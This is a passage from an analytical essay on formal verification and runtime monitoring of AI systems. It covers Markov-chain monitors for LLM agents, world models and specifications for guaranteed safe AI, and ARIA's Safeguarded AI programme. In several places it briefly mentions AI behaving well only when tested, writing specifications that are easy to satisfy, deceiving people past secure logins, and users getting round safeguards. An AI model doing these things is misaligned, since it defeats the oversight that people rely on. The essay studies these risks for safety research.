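independent runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs, however many states the system has. For an error of 0.1, it gives 185. With only 30 runs, the error could be as large as 0.25.

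An error of one percentage point is often too large for rare failures. If a robot crashes with probability 1.1%, an estimate based on 18,445 runs could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 2.1%. Reducing the error to 0.1 percentage points takes more than 1.8 million runs.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. As with random tests of ordinary programs, the estimate holds only while the system meets the same mix of conditions as in the runs, so runs on dry floors don't show how the system will perform on wet ones. The estimate also doesn't hold under attack, because an attacker chooses the inputs most likely to cause a failure instead of drawing them at random.

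### Models of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as searching the web, sending an email or moving a robot. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains how to model such an agent as a Kripke structure. Each state consists of the agent's task, memory and earlier actions. The transitions are the agent's actions, and the labels are facts such as "the user has logged in" or "personal data has been exposed".

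Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build Markov chains from an agent's logs. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.
2. A program translates each log into a sequence of states, where a state is a combination of these facts.
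3. It estimates the probability of each transition by counting. In 31 of 184 cases, for instance, the robot went from being in the kitchen with the stove off to having the stove on, which gives 16.85%.
4. While the robot works, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that it will never reach the unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold, the program either halts the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

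They tested this on simulated household tasks with the language model GPT-4o-mini:

| Response, with threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes, and the robot still completed most of the tasks it had completed without them. Halting the robot at the same threshold looks safer mainly because it finished so few tasks.

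A second test used driving software without a language model. At one threshold, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At a lower threshold, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

Wang and Wei used 30 runs per task. By their own analysis, estimating the probabilities for the household robot to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes between 530 and 100,000 runs. They present the monitor as useful in practice, not as certified, and the household results support that. The runs may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. For the household robot, Wang and Wei ran the language model at temperature 0, a setting that makes it pick the most likely word each time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which also fits Markov chains to agents' logs, warns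 that repeated trials at this setting may not be independent.

### What the next action depends on

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, and in half the runs a parcel is waiting at the front door. The robot leaves the kitchen in 80% of the runs with a parcel and in none of the others. If the expert didn't include the parcel among the facts, the chain gives a 40% probability of leaving in every case, which is too low when there is a parcel and too high when there isn't. A cautious model would give a range from 0 to 80%. Gross and colleagues' tool similarly gives a range when it can't distinguish fuel levels.

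*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows with a small example how merging two states can make the future depend on how the system reached the merged state. More runs wouldn't correct this mistake, and Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover it.

Deciding what to include in a state is particularly hard with language models, because any sentence in the prompt or the earlier conversation might affect the next action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the complete history is always a valid state. But the history grows with every step, so most of these states would occur only once in the logs, which is too few to estimate probabilities by counting. Some of the history therefore has to be left out, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* says there is no single correct way to do this.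 It recommends testing whether the chain fits the logs and reporting the result with every estimate.

Models without probabilities have a similar weakness. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from logs, with a transition wherever one step directly followed another, and uses them to predict agents' next steps and failures on eight sets of data. Suppose we build the simplest machine of this kind, with one state per action, from two logs:

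- read a public file, summarise, send
- read a private file, summarise, save

The machine also allows a sequence that never happened, in which the agent reads a private file, summarises it and sends the summary. A check that private data stays private would therefore raise an alarm that may be false. Without the second log, the machine would contain no private file, and the same check would pass. Such a machine can help predict what an agent usually does, but a passed check is weak evidence about the agent's rare behaviour.

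### After a change of prompt or version

Changing the prompt or the version of the language model changes the agent's policy. If engineers have a model of the environment, they can use it to compute the new Markov chain. If they learned the chain from logs, they need new runs, because the old frequencies describe the old agent. They may also need different states, because a new version may respond to a detail that the old one ignored. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* treats a simplified state as sufficient only for one fixed agent.

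Monitoring can also make later predictions less reliable. Wang and Wei's program learned the chain from runs collected beforehand, and it adds its warnings to the agent's prompt. The warnings are meant to change the agent's behavior, so the agent may no longer behave as the chain describes after receiving one.

Engineers can avoid this dependence by not predicting the language model's behavior. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* mentions models of an agent in which the language model may take any available action. A safety requirement that holds in such a model also holds for every prompt and every version of the language model, as long as the tools and surrounding software stay the same. The surrounding software then has to enforce the requirement by itself. Such a model can't show that the agent ever completes a task, because the language model in it may never finish.

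*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes software of this kind. Rules about the order of actions are translated into logic, and while the language model is writing a request to a tool, the program looks up the facts about the tool that the rules require. A list of past actions is enough to enforce a rule such as "log in before opening a customer's record". The rule about the stove is harder to enforce because someone has to act before the ten minutes are over, which requires a model of what may happen next.

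Any such rule also depends on what the program can observe. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests temporal rules on recorded attacks, including some with several steps that are each harmless alone. It finds that the rules' value depends as much on what the recordings contain as on what the rule language can express. If a log records that the agent read a file but not which one, no rule can determine whether the file was private.

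Programs often have to guess facts such as whether a message contains personal data. Suppose two detectors check each outgoing message, and each misses 1% of the messages that contain personal data. Both will miss 0.01% of those messages if their mistakes are independent, but 1% if they fail on the same messages. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper limits on the probability of a violation that hold however such mistakes are related. These limits still depend on the detectors' error rates, which someone has to measure on messages like those the agent will send.

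## Whether formal guarantees are possible for advanced AI systems

Some researchers want formal verification to give AI systems guarantees as strong as those society demands for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they think it can. Critics reply that it can't provide such guarantees against the dangers people worry about most, such as an engineered virus. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can model the world accurately enough, define harm precisely and find the proofs, and about how useful guarantees for narrower tasks would be.

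### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or computes an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

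The approach needs a world model because most harm happens outside the computer. Verifying an image classifier only requires relating its outputs to its inputs, but verifying that a program's drug recommendations won't poison anyone also requires modeling what happens after the program makes them.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing can replace such guarantees. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. On their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At level 8, testers know how much of the system's state space they haven't covered. At level 9, the verifier computes an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the proof.

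The verifier can check each plan that the AI system proposes, instead of analysing the system itself, and block any plan that lacks a proof, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions. The system can then be a trained network far too large for today's network verifiers.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest claim, that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They want computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to run only instructions that come with such a proof. They argue that an AI system can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes.

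They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. They infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property can't be proved from the axioms that describe a system, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI system may find. This inference holds for a computer with finitely many states if the axioms determine every transition. But axioms about the world outside the computer leave much undetermined, so if no proof exists, that shows only that the axioms allow a violation. The violation may be impossible in reality, like a spurious counterexample. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

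### How accurate a world model has to be

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. Its world model has to relate molecules to disease. According to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists can't yet identify much of the genetic material in the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, because even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured.

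A narrower requirement can be checked with much less knowledge of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues count a machine that provably can't synthesize certain pathogens among the easier goals. If engineers list the forbidden sequences, a program only has to compare strings of letters. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can be encoded in DNA in several ways, so a protein of 100 amino acids typically has more than 10⁴⁰ possible DNA sequences. The program can account for this by translating each order into its protein before comparing. But it can't determine whether a protein with three changed amino acids is still dangerous unless somebody supplies the biological knowledge. A customer could also order harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them at home.

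To the general charge that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then it meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct but demanding. If a system acts once a second for a year, ε must be below about one in three billion to keep this figure above 99%. Someone also has to find out what ε is, which is possible only by observation.

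They also argue that the most feared AI systems, those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, are possible only if sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. But a system with a harmful plan only needs to predict what happens along the path it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take. The system's predictions may also be encoded in a trained network in a form nobody can inspect.

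Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but it also means the guarantee is conditional, in the way Barwise described, on assumptions that nobody can prove.

Errors in the "if" part are more dangerous when the system is capable. Suppose one in every 10,000 plans that the verifier approves is harmful because of a mistake in the world model. If the system picked an approved plan at random, the chance of harm would be 1 in 10,000. But a system that searches a million approved plans for the cheapest will come across about a hundred harmful ones, and if they are cheap because they skip a precaution, it will probably choose one of them. An estimate of ε from ordinary operation wouldn't reveal this higher risk.

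People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the proof to cover every behaviour in a set of possible behaviours, rather than predicting what a person will do. The set is hard to choose. If it allows any pedestrian to jump in front of a car at any moment, hardly any moving car can be proved safe. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) warns that in city traffic such broad models are likely to produce too many false alarms to be useful. If engineers exclude this behaviour, they are making an empirical assumption about pedestrians.

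Seshia and colleagues therefore want designers to identify which assumptions a safety proof needs and have the car check them as it drives. Dalrymple and colleagues add a simpler backup controller, which takes over when an assumption fails. This can turn an unnoticed error in the model into an emergency stop, provided the car's sensors detect the failure in time to stop.

Researchers can test whether world models are accurate enough one domain at a time, though nobody will settle the question in general. They can log what happens and look for events that the model rules out, while another team, or an AI system, deliberately searches for such events. They might find none for years with a model of a computer network, but they would probably find one quickly with a model of human disease.

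### From pedestrians to harm

Nobody has a formula over pixels that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. According to *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, writing a specification for perception is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Seshia and colleagues propose writing an exact specification for the whole car instead of for its perception component. For example, a requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object can be stated in terms of positions, without mentioning pixels or pedestrians.

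This makes the requirement easy to state, but proving it still requires a description of what the camera will record when somebody crosses a wet road at night. The missing description of what pedestrians look like has become a gap in the world model. The *VERIFAI* toolkit can generate the camera's images with a simulator, but the results then apply to real streets only as far as the simulated images resemble real ones. Seshia is also a core author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so he apparently thinks engineers can work around the problem.

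For a car, physical distance captures much of what people mean by safety. A chatbot has no comparable quantity, because whether its advice harms anyone depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. To check this, the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a trained network, which is also difficult.

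Another possibility is to measure something that usually goes along with harm, such as the number of patients a hospital has to readmit. A system that has to keep this number low can do so by turning sick people away. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Learning a specification from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that different preferences can often explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

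Engineers can also forbid more than they need to, for instance by requiring that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world. A system that meets a strict enough specification is safe but may be useless, like the shielded agent on the frozen lake that never fetched the frisbee.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that these difficulties aren't peculiar to their approach, because most work on AI safety has to state formally what a system should aim for. They also expect AI systems to help, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications give different verdicts. This is a fair reply to anyone who trains a system to maximise a score, but a less convincing one to people who rely on testing, since a tester can recognise a harmful answer without a general definition of harm. A proof also covers cases nobody has looked at, so the definition of harm has to be right for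 those too.

One harmful plan that meets the specification shows that the specification is inadequate. If a determined search finds no such plan, that is evidence for the specification, but it doesn't prove that no such plan exists. People will sometimes disagree about whether a plan is harmful, and no experiment can resolve that.

### Cheaper proofs

The optimists' case is now strongest on finding proofs. Formal proofs, like certificates, are much easier to check than to find, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with only 300 lines of code. To find a proof, a program searches through strings of symbols, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Splitting a theorem into parts can make the search much shorter. For a proof made of 40 zeros and ones, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, but only about 2.1 million if a program can find each 20-symbol half separately.

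Trained networks are good at guessing which parts to try in a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro report that programs could prove 56.5% of one large collection of theorems without help in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Hubert and colleagues reported in *Nature* on formal reasoning at the level of mathematical olympiads.

The British research agency ARIA, which runs a programme on these ideas, had set aside £18 million to adapt AI systems to such work. It dropped the plan because many of these capabilities would probably arrive soon anyway, according to an interview it published (ARIA, 2025). Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the money went instead into tools for building and checking formal models.

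Proofs about programs are also becoming more urgent because AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. Ammann cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

Some proofs will remain too hard to find, because a program can still encode a problem as hard as factoring. But Tegmark and Omohundro don't need to verify every program, since AI systems could write programs that are easy to verify. They expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they acknowledge is controversial. Someone could easily show that a guarantee is possible for a particular system by publishing a proof and letting several independently written checkers examine it, but failing to find a proof wouldn't show that none exists.

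A proof relates one formal description to another, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model more accurate or a definition of harm more adequate. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that her world model fits and, independently, 80% confident that her specification excludes all serious harm. A flawless proof then gives her only 72% confidence that the system is safe. When proofs were hard to produce, they were an obvious place to look for weaknesses. Ammann expects that as they get easier to produce, trust will come to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully.

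Being able to produce a thousand proofs gives a team some indirect help, because it can use more detailed models and compare more versions of a specification. But if an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it may write a specification that is easy to satisfy, as language models have done in TLA+.

### Guarantees for narrower tasks

ARIA has moved towards domains where the model and the specification are easier to get right. Its early 2024 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement to deploy such AI only behind "gatekeepers", which check its outputs against a model and a specification.

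ARIA cancelled a planned second round of Safeguarded AI projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a related reason for the change. The programme was based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA considers false. The programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027.

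The results ARIA has highlighted so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now developing applications with companies. Ammann still describes convincing demonstrations on important systems as a goal. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, and did not report that a proof or a model had failed, so none of this shows that guarantees for advanced AI are impossible.

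Cybersecurity suits formal methods because a computer receives its inputs through a well-defined interface and engineers can state many requirements exactly. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the small operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, including attacks on a helicopter. ARIA's 2026 call for projects invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them, which is a good test because a successful attack would reveal a wrong assumption.

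Even a specification that is easy to write can fail to rule out what it was meant to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, and a persuasive AI system could get past a provably secure login in the same way.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it does not replace work on AI safety, and that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues see narrow guarantees as one layer of protection among several. These positions are closer than they look. If laboratories, power grids and data centres were much harder to break into, a hostile AI system would have fewer ways to do damage, although it could still deceive people or use unsecured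 equipment. How much narrow guarantees help therefore depends on how much of the potential damage would require breaking into the secured systems. Security researchers could estimate this by studying actual attacks.

Another practical problem is confirming that a proof applies to the system actually running. A company could publish a valid proof about one chatbot and run a different one on its servers, and a customer using it over the internet couldn't tell. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and mentions secure hardware and cryptographic methods as possible remedies.

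### What kind of theory a trained network allows

Engineers can derive a model of a program that someone designed from its code, then compare that model with what the designer was supposed to achieve. Nobody wrote down the rules that a trained network follows, so it may seem that people can only study it from the outside, as biologists study an animal, and that any theory of it would be wholly empirical.

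The file of weights determines what the network computes, apart from rounding, and a verifier can deduce from it that no small change to a certain image alters the answer. That result is a mathematical truth in the same sense as a theorem about a program. But nobody can deduce from the weights that the network recognises pedestrians, because that depends on how arrays of pixels relate to people on streets. It is an empirical hypothesis, which test images may support or refute. The Markov chains that researchers build from agents' logs are also empirical hypotheses. In the hierarchy that Angius and Tamburrini describe, the theory at the top usually comes from a design. For these chains it comes from the data at the bottom, so only new observations can test it.

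Trained networks also make correctness hard to define. For Turner, a specification has authority over a system, so a system that doesn't comply with it is at fault. For many networks, the closest thing to a specification is the set of training examples, which doesn't determine the right output for other inputs. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6. Both 2x and 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fit them, but for the input 4 the first gives 8 and the second gives 14. If the people who chose the examples had doubling in mind, 14 is wrong, but the examples don't rule it out.

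Suppose a network fails to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair. Angius and Tamburrini would look for the highest level that doesn't do what the level above requires. If the hardware executed the network correctly, the training program adjusted the weights as intended, and the weights fit every example, then the fault lies in the choice of examples, which included too few wheelchairs. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers will add more pictures of wheelchairs and train the network again. One can reasonably doubt that such a network implements a specification at all, because nobody can produce the one its weights are supposed to carry out.

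If a verifier checks only the plans a system proposes, as a shield checks actions, people need a theory of the world the plans would affect, but they don't need a theory of the network.

Another approach is to turn the network into an ordinary program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool examined it and produced Python code for the same task, and his team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof covers the Python code, so the guarantee applies only when that code runs in place of the network. The proof was also possible only because addition has an exact definition. If a tool extracted a readable program for recognising pedestrians, engineers could study its rules and perhaps spot some bad ones, but they would have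 no exact definition of a pedestrian to verify it against.
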